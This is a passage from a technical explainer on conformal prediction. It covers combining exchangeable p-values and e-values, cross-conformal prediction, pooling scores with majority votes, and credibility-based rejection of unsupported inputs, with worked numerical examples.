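*Combining exchangeable p-values* (Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas, 2024) explains why the limits above also apply to any symmetric rule that is valid for exchangeable p-values. Randomly shuffling a set of p-values makes them exchangeable, and a symmetric rule returns the same result before and after the shuffle. If the rule is valid for exchangeable p-values, it is therefore valid under any dependence.

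An improvement therefore has to use the order of the p-values. Gasparin and colleagues double the average of the first p-value, the first two, the first three and so on, and take the lowest result. For 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 in that order, the doubled averages are 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, so the combined p-value is 0.12. In the opposite order, they are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, so the combined p-value is 0.16, the same as under the ordinary rule.

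Taking the lowest of several results is usually invalid, as with Rüger's rules. It is valid here because of a stronger version of Markov's inequality for exchangeable quantities. The ordinary version limits the probability that the average of all the scores reaches 1, and the stronger version puts the same limit on the probability that the running average ever reaches 1. A user can also keep adding new random splits and stop when the result settles, without losing the guarantee.

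The order of the p-values must not depend on their values. If the user sorted them from low to high, the rule would return twice the smallest, and with three p-values at ε = 0.05 it could reject true labels 7.5% of the time. P-values from different classifiers are not usually exchangeable, but the user can shuffle them once before applying the rule.

In one example from Gasparin and colleagues, with three p-values that were usually independent and sometimes identical, the ordered version of Rüger's rule rejected a false hypothesis 62% of the time, compared with 51% for the original. The ordered version of Bonferroni is no better than the original, because the lowest running minimum is the overall minimum. Gasparin and colleagues recommend the ordered version of Hommel's rule when the strength of the dependence is unknown, and the ordered version of twice the median when the dependence is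 thought to be strong.

Randomization can also improve these rules. For example, twice the average p-value remains valid under any dependence when divided by 2 − U, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the data. The average is then multiplied by a number between 1 and 2 instead of by 2. However, the guarantee is lost if a user who dislikes the result draws U again.

### Cross-conformal prediction

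Cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk tested on the Spambase messages, divides the n labelled examples into k equal parts, or folds, and computes a valid p-value from each. Its result is roughly the average of these k p-values, so it depends directly on the factor of 2.

Vovk's original version is only roughly an average, because it pools all the comparisons and counts the new example once, while the exact average counts it once per fold. With 1,000 examples and ten folds, an input stranger than every known example gets a p-value of 1/101 from the exact average and 1/1,001 from the pooled version.

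The average of valid p-values must be doubled to give a valid p-value, so the averaged version guarantees an error rate of at most 2ε. *Improving the statistical efficiency of cross-conformal prediction* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2025) gives a slightly weaker bound for the pooled version, 2ε + 2(1 − ε)(k − 1)/(n + k). With ε = 0.05 and the numbers above, this is 11.7%, compared with 10% for the averaged version. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% with the averaged version requires ε = 0.025.

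Vovk found that actual error rates are usually close to ε. The worst case requires p-values that offset each other exactly, as in the example with p₁ and p₂, and models trained on overlapping data rarely produce such p-values. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) proves that cross-conformal sets approach full conformal sets as the data grow if the scores are stable, meaning they change little when the training data change slightly. With unstable models, the error rate can lie between ε and 2ε.

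Since the folds have equal size, their p-values for the true label are exchangeable. Gasparin and Ramdas use this to shrink the prediction sets in three ways. The first takes the lowest running average over the folds, the second divides the average by 2 − U, and the third takes the lowest running average and also divides the first fold's p-value by 2 − U. All three keep the guaranteed error rate of 2ε.

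They tested the variants on predicting numbers, where the prediction set is usually an interval. One task was to predict how often readers shared online news articles, with 10,000 articles, ten folds and ε = 0.1. The averaged version covered the true value about 90% of the time, and so did the variant with running averages, whose intervals were only slightly shorter. The two variants with a random number gave clearly shorter intervals, but their coverage fell to about 85%. The guarantee allows an error rate of up to 20%, and the averaged version's was only about 10%, so these two variants could shorten the intervals by making more errors. Someone content with guaranteed coverage of 80% could have used split conformal prediction at ε = 0.2, which gave the shortest intervals of all.

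The variants did better with little data and an unstable model. In a simulation with 100 examples and five folds, the averaged version's mean interval length peaked at 404, when each model had as many predictors as training examples. Running averages reduced the peak to 102, and adding the random number reduced it to 100. With 25 to 60 predictors, the third variant also gave shorter intervals than split conformal prediction at 2ε.

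Averaging p-values causes the gap between the guaranteed and the usual error rate. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) notes that cross-conformal prediction has no such gap when it instead averages e-values, a different measure of evidence.

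## Combining e-values, scores or prediction sets

The user can also combine several models without merging their p-values, by averaging e-values, pooling the models' scores before calibration, or taking a vote across the finished prediction sets.

### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It works like the payout from a $1 bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against the hypothesis.

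We might suspect that the coin that gave 15 heads in 20 tosses lands heads 70% of the time. To get an e-value, we divide the probability of the tosses under this suspicion by their probability for a fair coin. Each head contributes a factor of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each tail a factor of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the e-value is 1.4¹⁵ × 0.6⁵ = 12.1. For a fair coin, the two factors are equally likely and average 1, so the expected value of the product is also 1. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2020) cites a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, by which an e-value between 10 and about 32 is strong evidence.

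By Markov's inequality, the e-value of a true hypothesis is 1/ε or more with probability at most ε. Its reciprocal, capped at 1, is therefore a valid p-value. For the coin, this p-value is 1/12.1 = 0.083, compared with 0.021 from the ordinary test, so only the ordinary test rejects fairness at ε = 0.05. Vovk and Wang prove that no other conversion improves on the reciprocal, because some e-values equal t with probability exactly 1/t and are otherwise 0. Converting a p-value to an e-value also loses power. For example, one valid formula, 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5, whose reciprocal is a p-value of 0.2.

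In return, e-values are easy to combine. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on each other. The average of several e-values therefore has an expected value of at most 1, so it is also an e-value and needs no correction factor. The same holds for a weighted average if the user fixes the weights in advance. Vovk and Wang prove that no other symmetric rule gives a higher result than the plain average, except when its result is 1 or less, which is useless as evidence.

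The product of independent e-values is also an e-value, much as Fisher's method multiplies independent p-values. Three copies of one model are not independent, so if each gives an e-value of 4, multiplying them to get 64 is unjustified, and the correct combined value is their average, 4.

The average can also be high enough to reject a label when one model misses an unsupported input. If two distance scores each give a label an e-value of 30 and a signed margin gives it 0, the average is 20, just enough to reject the label at ε = 0.05.

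### Conformal e-prediction

If a nonconformity score is always positive, dividing the new example's score by the average of all n + 1 scores, including its own, gives an e-value. Doing this for every example gives n + 1 ratios that sum to n + 1. If the proposed label is correct, the examples are exchangeable, so all the ratios have the same expected value, which must be 1.

In the digit example, the 19 calibration scores sum to 19. The letter K scores 4.2 when labelled 4, so its e-value for that label is 4.2/(23.2/20) = 3.6. The reciprocal is 0.28, whereas the conformal p-value was 0.05. More calibration data would only partly help. With 999 calibration scores that average 1, the e-value test rejects at ε = 0.05 only if a new score reaches 20.4, but a rank-based test only requires the score to be in the highest 5%.

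Unlike p-values, e-values depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Squaring every score leaves the K's p-value at 0.05 but raises its e-value from 3.6 to 8.3, and taking fourth powers raises it to 17. The user has to choose any such transformation in advance. A good score for e-values is many times larger for wrong labels than for right ones.

Vovk (2020), in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*, points out that the 1998 method based on support vectors already produced e-values. When 5% of the examples are support vectors, a new example gets an e-value of 20 if it is one of them and 0 otherwise. P-values replaced e-values because p-values lead to prediction sets with a simple guarantee about errors. With smoothed p-values, errors are also independent when examples arrive one at a time, so a low error probability leads to a low error frequency. Vovk saw little use for conformal e-prediction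 on its own, but saw a clear advantage in averaging e-values over the folds of cross-conformal prediction.

*Aggregation in conformal e-classification* studies this use in simulations with 12,000 training examples that have labels but no inputs. It measures quality by the average logarithm of the e-values for false labels. More folds always gave better results with p-values, but with e-values the best number was three for ten labels and ten for 100 labels. For two labels, it was better to reverse the usual roles by training on one fold and calibrating on the rest. Since no number of folds suits every problem, the paper proposes averaging over many random splits, in a proportion the user chooses or in random proportions if the user doesn't know what would suit.

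Averaging also makes the results more stable. In one experiment, 1,000 random splits of the same data gave e-values for the rarest label that fell into two clusters, one above 800 and one below. A user with a single split would get a value from either cluster by chance. The measured quality also rose with the number of splits, but the paper warns that this may be an artefact, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. The paper uses different quality measures for e-values and p-values, so it does not establish whether e-values or p-values give smaller prediction sets.

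*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) describes uses of e-values that p-values do not allow. One is to fix the size of the prediction set and let the data determine the coverage. Another is to give a guarantee that remains valid as data arrive in batches.

### Pooling scores before calibration

If three models each give an example a nonconformity score, the sum of those scores is also a nonconformity score. When the models and the formula are fixed before calibration, ranking a new example's sum among the calibration sums gives an ordinary conformal p-value with the usual guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the models are dependent, because the user calibrates only once, on the combined score. Gauraha and Spjuth's method of averaging scores works this way, and so does Toccaceli and Gammerman's recalibration of combined p-values, which uses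 p-values as the scores.

A weighted sum of the models' scores may work better if some models are more reliable than others, but the user must fit the weights on labelled data separate from the calibration examples, as with learned combinations of p-values. If the user chooses weights that give small prediction sets on the calibration examples, the chosen weights will tend to be ones that happen to make those examples' scores low, so the new example's score is no longer exchangeable with theirs.

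As an extreme case, suppose the user has ten equally good, independent candidate scores, each uniform between 0 and 1 for correct labels. With 19 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the highest calibration score. If the user picks the candidate with the lowest threshold, the test rejects the true label 14% of the time. With two candidates, the rate is 7.4%. The effect is usually smaller because different weightings of the same models give similar scores, and larger calibration sets make the thresholds vary less by chance.

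Pooling also requires the scores to be on comparable scales, or the model with the largest scores dominates the sum. Alami, Zakharia and Ben Taieb (2026), in *Symmetric Aggregation of Conformity Scores for Efficient Uncertainty Sets*, solve this with a method called SACP (symmetric aggregated conformal prediction). For each proposed label, it works as follows:

1. For each model, divide every score by the average of all n + 1 scores, the new one included.
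2. For each example, add up the scaled scores from all the models.
3. Rank the new example's sum among the calibration sums, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

For example, the clear 4 scored 2.4 as a 9, which scales to 2.4/(21.4/20) = 2.24. If a second model gives the same image and label a score of 300, and its 19 calibration scores average 100, its scaled score is 300/(2,200/20) = 2.73. Both models contribute about equally to the sum of 4.97.

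The scaled scores are the e-values defined above, but SACP uses them only to put the models on one scale. The last step uses ranks, so the method avoids the loss of power from Markov's inequality. Each average includes the new example, which treats all n + 1 examples alike and keeps them exchangeable without a second calibration set.

Alami and colleagues tested SACP on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, using five neural networks and 20 random splits of the data. The score was one minus the softmax value. The table shows averages at ε = 0.05. For the two majority votes, discussed below, they halved each network's ε to guarantee 95% coverage.

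| Method | Coverage | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 95.1% | 1.53 |
| Majority vote | 98.8% | 2.09 |
| Majority vote with a random threshold | 94.8% | 1.51 |
| Weighted sum of scores, with separate data for the weights | 94.8% | 1.29 |
| SACP | 95.0% | 1.31 |
| SACP with a tuned exponent | 94.9% | 1.28 |

Pooling the scores gave clearly smaller prediction sets than the best network alone. The differences among the three pooling methods were no larger than the variation between random splits. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, the prediction sets contained 0.956 labels on average with SACP and 0.958 with the best single model, so there was almost nothing to gain from pooling.

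The tuned version raises each scaled score to a power before adding them, and picks the power that gives the smallest average set on the test inputs. This is the kind of search described above, so the coverage guarantee for a power fixed in advance does not apply, although Alami and colleagues argue that it does because every power is valid. The loss of coverage seems slight when only one number is tuned. On MNIST, coverage was 94.8% for a target of 95% and 89.7% for a target of 90%.

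All the test images again belonged to known classes. SACP can detect an unsupported input only if at least some of the models' scores for it are high.

### Letting prediction sets vote

Sometimes the user has only prediction sets, for example because several hospitals share their models' sets but not the scores or p-values behind them. The user can then keep every label that appears in more than half of the sets.

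To prove this, let each model's error be 1 if its set omits the true label and 0 otherwise. Each error has an expected value of at most ε, so their average does too. The vote drops the true label only if the average error is at least 1/2, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most ε/(1/2) = 2ε. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, note that this argument amounts to averaging e-values, since each error divided by ε is an e-value.

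With three models, the vote errs only when at least two omit the true label, so its error rate is at most 1.5ε, or 7.5% at ε = 0.05. The vote reaches this bound if each of the three pairs of models errs together 2.5% of the time and no model errs otherwise. Each model belongs to two pairs and so errs 5% of the time, but the vote errs 7.5% of the time. If the models are identical, the vote errs 5% of the time, and if their errors are independent, only 0.7%.

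Voting is equivalent to Rüger's rule for the median p-value. A model's set contains a label if the label's p-value is above ε, so with an odd number of models, a majority of the sets contain the label exactly when the median p-value is above ε. For p-values of 0.04, 0.04 and 1, the vote at ε = 0.05 drops the label. It would also drop the label if the first two p-values were 0.0001, because the vote does not depend on how far below ε a p-value is.

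Cherubin (2018), in *Majority vote ensembles of conformal predictors*, calculated the ε each model should use to reach a given overall error rate. For three models and a target of 5%, each can use an ε of about 13.5% if their errors are independent, but only 3.3% if nothing is known about their dependence. The table shows the average number of labels left at a target of 5%, with each vote's actual error rate in brackets. The digits have ten possible labels and the colour photographs have 20.

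| Data and models | Best single model | Vote, any dependence | Vote, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: decision tree, logistic regression, support vector machine | 1.66 | 6.41 (0%) | 3.20 (6%) |
| Digits: nearest neighbours, logistic regression, support vector machine | 1.42 | 2.10 (1%) | 1.28 (8%) |
| Photographs: nearest neighbours, random forest, decision tree | 16.29 | 18.57 (1%) | 14.99 (9%) |

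The vote with a guarantee did worse than the best single model every time. The vote that assumed independence beat that model twice, but made too many errors. On the digits, nearest neighbours alone left an average of 1.42 labels at an error rate of 5% and 1.22 at 10%, so at 8% it would have left about 1.3, as many as the vote. Part of the problem was that the support vector machine voted for an average of 9.46 of the ten labels.

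Gasparin and Ramdas shrink the merged set without weakening the 2ε guarantee. They put the sets in random order and keep a label only if it has a majority among the first two sets, the first three, and so on until all the sets are included. Alternatively, they replace the threshold of one half with a random number between one half and 1. They also allow weighted votes if the user chooses the weights before seeing the sets.

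They tested these methods by predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, using four models at ε = 0.05. The simple vote gave intervals with an average width of 29.5 and 95.1% coverage. Random order reduced the width to 20.7, but coverage fell to 91.8%. A random forest alone gave intervals with an average width of 13.3 and 94.9% coverage. As with the digits, the best model alone did better than voting, so voting mainly protects users who don't know which model is best.

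For an unsupported input, the vote can produce an empty set if each model rejects every label or if each returns a different single label. If three networks return {4}, {7} and {9} for the letter K, no label has a majority and the merged set is empty, although no individual network returned an empty set. This is a useful warning, but a badly written digit could cause the same disagreement. For genuine inputs, the merged set is empty with probability at most 2ε, because an empty set always omits the true label.

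### Several photographs of one object

Users of the plant identification app Pl@ntNet often submit several photographs of the same plant, so a single model produces a p-value for each species from each photograph. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* derives the exact joint distribution of the true species' p-values, assuming that the new photographs' scores for that species are exchangeable with its calibration scores. Every way of interleaving the new scores with the calibration scores is then equally likely.

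With 19 calibration images of a species and three new photographs, there are 1,540 ways to interleave the scores. All three new scores are higher than every calibration score in only one of them, so the probability of this is 1/1,540, or 0.00065. Three photographs provide much more evidence than three models judging one photograph, because each photograph is a new draw. The three p-values are not quite independent, since they share a calibration set. If they were independent, the probability would be 1/8,000.

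The exact distribution also improves the majority vote. With ten photographs and 19 calibration images, the probability that at least three photographs of the true species score above every calibration image is 3.3%. At ε = 0.05, the user can therefore drop a species once the tests on three of the ten photographs reject it. An ordinary vote requires five rejections, and to guarantee 5% overall it must test each photograph at ε = 0.025, which is impossible with only 19 calibration images.

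One simulation used ten classes and a classifier with 49% accuracy. At ε = 0.1, one of the paper's scores based on sorted p-values reduced the average prediction set from 6.6 labels with one observation to 3.6 with 20. The paper also tested the methods on 688 plant species, using a network with 43% accuracy. The ordinary vote kept nearly all the species when it used the softmax values unchanged, probably because many scores were tied at 0 or 1. The methods based on sorted p-values gave much smaller sets after a few photographs.

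However, the experiment grouped random photographs of the same species, not photographs of the same plant, so exchangeability held by design. Three photographs of one wilted plant in poor light will probably all look strange, and then they provide little more evidence than one. The 1/1,540 above would greatly overstate the evidence against the true species. The paper leaves such dependent photographs to future work.

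### Comparing the three routes

| Route | What each model must supply | Guaranteed error rate | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the e-values and reject a label at 1/ε or more | One e-value per label | At most ε, under any dependence | Low, unless wrong labels get extremely high scores |
| Pool the scores and calibrate once | Scores for a shared calibration set | At most ε, and close to it if there are no ties | Usually the highest |
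| Let the prediction sets vote | One prediction set | At most 2ε, under any dependence | Low, because the strength of the evidence is lost |

None of the three methods takes much computation once the models have run. The main requirement for pooling scores is labelled data, since every model must score the same calibration examples and learning weights takes further examples. Pooling is generally the best choice when these data are available. Voting is the natural choice when only the prediction sets are available. Averaging e-values makes most sense when the models can't share calibration data and a few of them may provide very strong evidence that the others don't.

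## Rejecting an input because no label fits

The credibility rule rejects an input when its credibility, the largest p-value for any label, is at most ε, which is exactly when its prediction set is empty. At ε = 0.05, a digit classifier using this rule rejects the image of the letter K (credibility 0.05) and keeps the clear 4 (0.70) and the sloppy digit (0.60).

Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, show why the rule is useful with a postal digit that a support vector machine misclassified. The image was a 6, but the two highest p-values were 1.43% for "4" and 1.07% for "2", so the machine predicted "4" with a confidence of 98.93%. The credibility rule rejects this image at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.01, the rule accepts the image with the prediction set {2, 4}, which omits the true label.

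### How often the rule rejects genuine inputs

An input is genuine if its true label is on the list and it is exchangeable with the calibration examples. The credibility of a genuine input is at least the p-value of its true label, and the probability that this p-value is ε or less is at most ε. The rule therefore rejects a genuine input with probability at most ε. With class-conditional p-values, the same limit holds for each digit separately, by the same argument.

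A post office that uses ε = 0.05 therefore sends, on average, at most 50 of every 1,000 genuine digits to a clerk as unreadable. The number is usually lower. Suppose a machine only has to tell 4s from 9s, and the true label's p-value is at most 0.05 for 50 of 1,000 genuine digits. If the wrong label fits 20 of those 50, the machine misreads those 20 and rejects only the other 30.

Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, call credibility a common choice for deciding what to reject, and describe it as how well the training set supports the prediction. They set ε at the bend in the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, rather than fixing it beforehand. If the user finds the bend on separate data, the proof still holds, but the limit on false rejections is then whatever ε the bend gives.

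### Why unsupported inputs can still pass

The proof assumes exchangeability, so it gives no guarantee of rejecting foreign inputs such as the letter K. If a foreign source produces images whose scores for the label "4" are distributed like those of genuine 4s, at least 95% of them pass at ε = 0.05. If the source produces only images that look like typical 4s, all of them pass. No ε strictly between 0 and 1 rules this out, and lowering ε to reject fewer genuine digits lets more foreign inputs through.

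*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) uses a simulation to show how much valid tests can differ in this respect. The simulated data had ten features. The two known classes differed only in the first feature, and the outliers were unusual only in the second. All the tests used ε = 0.05 and differed only in the score.

| What the score compares | Outliers rejected | Known inputs given only the correct label | Coverage of the two classes |
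|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the class alone | 46% | 57% | 96%, 97% |
| Density of the class relative to all training data | 20% | 94% | 94%, 95% |
| Density of the class relative to the new, unlabelled inputs | 84% | 95% | 96%, 97% |

Coverage was close to 95% in every row, but the share of outliers that passed ranged from 16% to 80%. The score in the middle row behaves like a classifier's probability. It ignores the second feature because that feature doesn't help separate the known classes. The bottom row is Guan and Tibshirani's method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets). It trains a classifier to separate each known class from a batch of new inputs, so it can learn that the second feature matters, but only if the batch already contains outliers.

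Such a batch can also be used to estimate the miss rate. Suppose 47 of 1,000 new inputs get empty sets, and inputs from known classes get them 3% of the time. If 900 of the new inputs belong to known classes, they account for 27 of the empty sets. The other 20 must come from the 100 outliers, so the test misses 80% of them. To estimate how many new inputs belong to known classes, Guan and Tibshirani look at the scores most typical of each class and count the new inputs that have them. This works only if outliers never have such scores.

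The estimate matched the true miss rate reasonably well for a classifier that had learned the digits 0 to 5 and then received all ten. In data on network connections, about 3.5% of the new connections were kinds of intrusion missing from the training data. At ε = 0.0005, BCOPS rejected an estimated 95% of these, and its estimated accuracy on the known kinds was almost perfect.

### Rejection for novelty and for ambiguity

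A program that must give a single label has to reject both the K and the sloppy digit. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish novelty rejection, where no label is left, from ambiguity rejection, where more than one is. At ε = 0.05, input A is labeled "4", input B is an ambiguity rejection with the set {4, 9}, and input C is a novelty rejection. A clerk who receives B only has to choose between two digits, but for C the clerk has to decide whether the image shows a digit at all.

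An empty set is a sign of novelty only when ε is small. Raising ε to 0.60 empties the set for input B without making the image more novel. Gammerman and Vovk advise looking at several values of ε, and give the example of a patient with abdominal pain. The p-values were 80.56% for dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis, and 5.72% for an inflamed gallbladder. Both diagnoses remain at ε = 0.05, but only dyspepsia remains at ε = 0.10. However, a doctor who picks ε for each patient after seeing the p-values can no longer quote it as an error rate.

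Lowering ε can thus increase or reduce the total number of rejections. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, a paper on checking portrait photographs, reports 90% single-label sets, 4% ambiguous sets and 6% empty sets. As ε fell, the system at first rejected fewer photographs because the empty sets disappeared, then more because ambiguous sets became common. At similar rejection rates, ordinary thresholds tuned on the calibration data let through no more faulty photographs than the conformal system, but they lacked its guarantee for each class.

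### Empty sets use up the permitted errors

For a genuine input, an empty set is always an error. With two labels, a set containing both never is, so all the other errors fall on the single-label answers. This gives

error rate among single-label answers = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single),

assuming smoothed p-values, for which the overall error rate is exactly ε. In the example with 4s and 9s, 30 of the 50 errors are empty sets. If another 100 digits keep both labels, 870 get one label and 20 of those answers are wrong, a rate of 2.3% instead of 5%. With three or more labels, sets with several labels can also be wrong, so the formula gives an upper limit.

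In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) predicted gender from photographs of celebrities. In this extreme case, nearly all errors were empty prediction sets, so the single-label answers were almost always right.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the formula and estimate the rate as (nε − e)/s, where n is the number of inputs, e the number of empty sets and s the number of single-label sets. The estimate needs no true labels, so a user can plot it against the share of inputs rejected before choosing ε. They tried this on three data sets:

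- With 1,055 chemicals and a nearest-neighbour score, at most about 40% of inputs ever got a single label. The program had to reject at least 60% of them, whatever the value of ε.
- On the Spambase messages, a random forest with 500 training and 500 calibration examples could reach very low error rates, but perhaps only by rejecting more messages than a user would accept.
- On housing data from California, they added newly labelled examples to the training set after each of ten batches. The estimate was noisy at high ε, where many sets were empty and few had one label.

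A program that keeps using one calibration set may have an error rate above ε for as long as it runs. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues keep the error rate below a target with probability 1 − δ by setting ε to the target minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2h)), where h is the number of calibration examples. With h = 500 and δ = 0.05, they subtract 5.5 percentage points, so a 10% target requires ε = 0.045 and a 5% target cannot be guaranteed this way. The exact distribution that Angelopoulos and colleagues derived allows a larger ε, about 0.08, for the 10% target. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also use the lowered ε in the formula for single-label answers, but their argument supports only the original target, which gives a higher limit.

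Unsupported inputs make the estimate badly misleading. If the genuine digits in the batch of 900 genuine digits and 100 outliers behave as before, they produce 27 empty sets and 18 wrong single-label answers. If 80 of the outliers get one label and the other 20 get empty sets, the batch has 863 single-label answers and 47 empty sets. The estimate is then (50 − 47)/863, or 0.3%, but 98 of the 863 answers, or 11.4%, are wrong. The estimate wrongly counts the outliers' empty sets among the 50 expected errors. If there are clearly more than nε empty sets, the estimate becomes negative, which at least shows that the inputs are not all genuine.

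### Scoring how typical an input is within each class

A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given the input x. This probability can be near 1 even if x is improbable under every class. Hechtlinger and colleagues instead scored inputs by p(x|y), the density of class y at x, which is low for every label when x is such an input.

Their method is class-conditional conformal prediction with the negative density as the score. It estimates the density of each class separately, so a user can add or remove classes without retraining the others. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as they rank inputs in roughly the right order.

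They applied this to ImageNet, using 2,048 features from a trained network and one density estimate for each of the 1,000 classes. Choosing the class with the highest density was correct for 72% of images, compared with 79% for the network. At ε = 0.5, the sets contained 2.7 labels on average and 25.2% were empty.

The tests on foreign images were small:

- At ε = 0.01, the method rejected all 100 images of random noise. An ordinary network gave its favourite label for them, "kite", an average probability of only 0.08, so these were easy to recognise as strange.
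- At ε = 0.5, it rejected all 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock. The ordinary network gave seven of them a label with probability above 0.5.
- It rejected a famous boxing photograph at values of ε down to 0.55. ImageNet has no class for boxing, and the ordinary network chose "volleyball".

The second and third tests used levels too high for practical use, since at ε = 0.5 the method also rejects a quarter of genuine images. At ε = 0.05, the method would have kept at least one label for the boxing photograph.

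Hechtlinger and colleagues acknowledged that estimating each class separately ignores what distinguishes it from the others, and that evaluating so many density estimates is slow. Guan and Tibshirani developed BCOPS to address the first problem. That problem explains the 57% in the top row of their table, because the nine features that the classes share obscure the one that separates them, so many inputs keep both labels. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) examines BCOPS when some training labels are wrong. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a score that produces single-label sets more often, which helps with ambiguous inputs but isn't meant to detect unsupported ones.

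### Three hard cases

The rule can wrongly accept a new kind of object that resembles one known class. When a capital O looks exactly like a zero, for example, its p-value for "0" is as high as a genuine zero's, so the rule accepts it. Guan and Tibshirani's estimate of the miss rate doesn't reveal this error, because it counts the O as a zero.

The rule could keep false rejections below 5% overall and still reject every member of a rare subgroup. This could happen to 7s with a crossbar if they make up 2% of the digits in the post and the training data contain few of them. Class-conditional p-values help somewhat. If a tenth of all digits are 7s, then a fifth of 7s are crossed, so a rule that rejects at most 5% of 7s can reject at most a quarter of the crossed ones. If the program can detect the crossbar, ranking crossed 7s only among themselves lowers that limit to 5%.

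Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest a similar separation by sex or age when predicting Alzheimer's disease. The user can then estimate the error rate of single-label answers in each group by counting the group's empty and single-label sets. This doesn't work for groups defined by the true label, because the true label of an input with an empty set is unknown.

Whether an input midway between two classes gets an empty set depends on the score. Suppose the score is one minus the softmax value and the threshold at ε = 0.05 is 0.3. A sloppy digit with softmax values of 0.5 for "4" and 0.5 for "9" scores 0.5 under both labels and gets an empty set. A letter K with a softmax value of 0.97 for some digit scores 0.03 under that digit and is accepted. Hechtlinger and colleagues point out that inputs with equal probabilities for all labels are the first to get empty sets under such scores, although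 they should keep every label. The margin score that Artelt and colleagues use has the same defect, because the best label is most nonconforming when the top two are tied.

With a density score, the result for a point between two classes depends on whether there are examples in that region. If 4s and 9s overlap there, the point has a reasonable density under both classes and keeps both labels. If the region has no examples, both densities are low and the prediction set is correctly empty.

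### Two null hypotheses

The credibility rule presumes that an input is supported until the evidence says otherwise. One can also start from the opposite presumption.

| Null hypothesis | What happens without enough evidence | Error that the test limits | Error without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input is supported | The program accepts the input | Rejecting a genuine digit | Accepting a K |
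| No class stands out | The program abstains | Answering when no class stands out | Rejecting a genuine digit |

Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) take the second approach in *p-DkNN*, with tests inside a neural network. Their method compares the input's distances to nearby examples of each class and answers only if one class is significantly closer, so a low p-value is a reason to accept the input. They argue that this suits safety-critical uses, where a wrong answer does more harm than none. However, it also causes more false rejections. On handwritten digits, which the classifier identified with about 99% accuracy, a strict version rejected 10% of genuine images.

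This guarantee doesn't cover every unsupported input, because an input can be far from all known examples and still be much closer to one class than to the others. Dziedzic and colleagues tested this with three clusters of points in a plane, setting every method to accept 96.5% of genuine points. An ordinary softmax threshold accepted all the points in a distant group beyond one cluster and 91.5% of those in a group between clusters. *p-DkNN* rejected every point in both groups, but its hypothesis test alone would have accepted all the points in the distant group and 47% of those in the other. It rejected those points because it also limits the distance to the predicted class.

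Misses can be bounded if the known data show how new labels arise. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* tests the hypothesis that an input's label is new. Suppose a face-recognition program has 999 labelled photographs, and 49 people appear in only one. If the next photograph shows a new person, 50 of the 1,000 photographs show someone who appears only once. Each photograph is equally likely to come last, so the p-value for "new" is 50/1,000 = 0.05 without using the face itself. Comparing the face with those 49 photographs can lower the p-value to 0.001.

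The prediction set includes a "joker", which stands for every unseen person, unless the test rejects the hypothesis that the person is new. The probability that a person is new *and* the set lacks the joker is at most the level chosen for this test. At a level of 0.01, the set could therefore lack the joker for every new person if new people make up 1% of inputs.

In experiments on celebrity photographs, the target coverage was 80%. Ordinary prediction sets fell short of it when there were few labelled photographs, because many people in the test photographs did not appear in the labelled ones. Sets with the joker met the target with 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photographs. These sets used a tuned version of the method, whose guarantee is not exact for finite data. A second test, of the hypothesis that the label is already known, lets the program answer with the joker alone.

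This approach assumes that new labels will continue to appear as they did in the labelled data. A digit classifier's data contain many examples of each label, so no label occurs only once. With 999 examples, the p-value for "new" is therefore 1/1,000 for every input, including an image of the letter K, and the test rules out a new label at any usual significance level.

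## Testing for outliers with several detectors and on many inputs

The credibility rule tests every label separately and rejects an input if none of them fits. A simpler test leaves the labels out. Its null hypothesis is that the input comes from the same source as the calibration data, and it needs a score s(x) that depends only on the input, such as the distance to the nearest training example. With n calibration inputs, the label-free conformal p-value is

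p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

The usual ranking argument applies, so a genuine input gets a p-value of at most ε with probability at most ε. The calibration inputs need no labels, so a post office could calibrate the test on 999 unread digits, provided no letters are mixed in.

A user can make a label-free score from any other score by taking its lowest value over the labels. The letter K scored 4.2 as a 4, 3.8 as a 9 and 5.0 as a 7, so its label-free score is 3.8. Credibility ranks this lowest score among the calibration images' scores for their true labels, while the label-free p-value ranks it among their lowest scores, which are equal or smaller. The label-free p-value is therefore never higher than the credibility if all labels share one calibration set. As a result, the label-free test catches at least as many outliers, meaning inputs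 from a different source, but raises more false alarms. In the example with 4s and 9s, the credibility rule rejected 30 of 1,000 genuine digits at ε = 0.05, whereas a label-free test would reject about 50.

Users rarely compute just one such p-value. They may run several detectors on one input to make a single decision, or run one detector on many inputs and make a separate decision for each. In the second case, the p-values depend on each other only because they share a calibration set. The two situations need different corrections.

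### How the false-alarm rate depends on the calibration set

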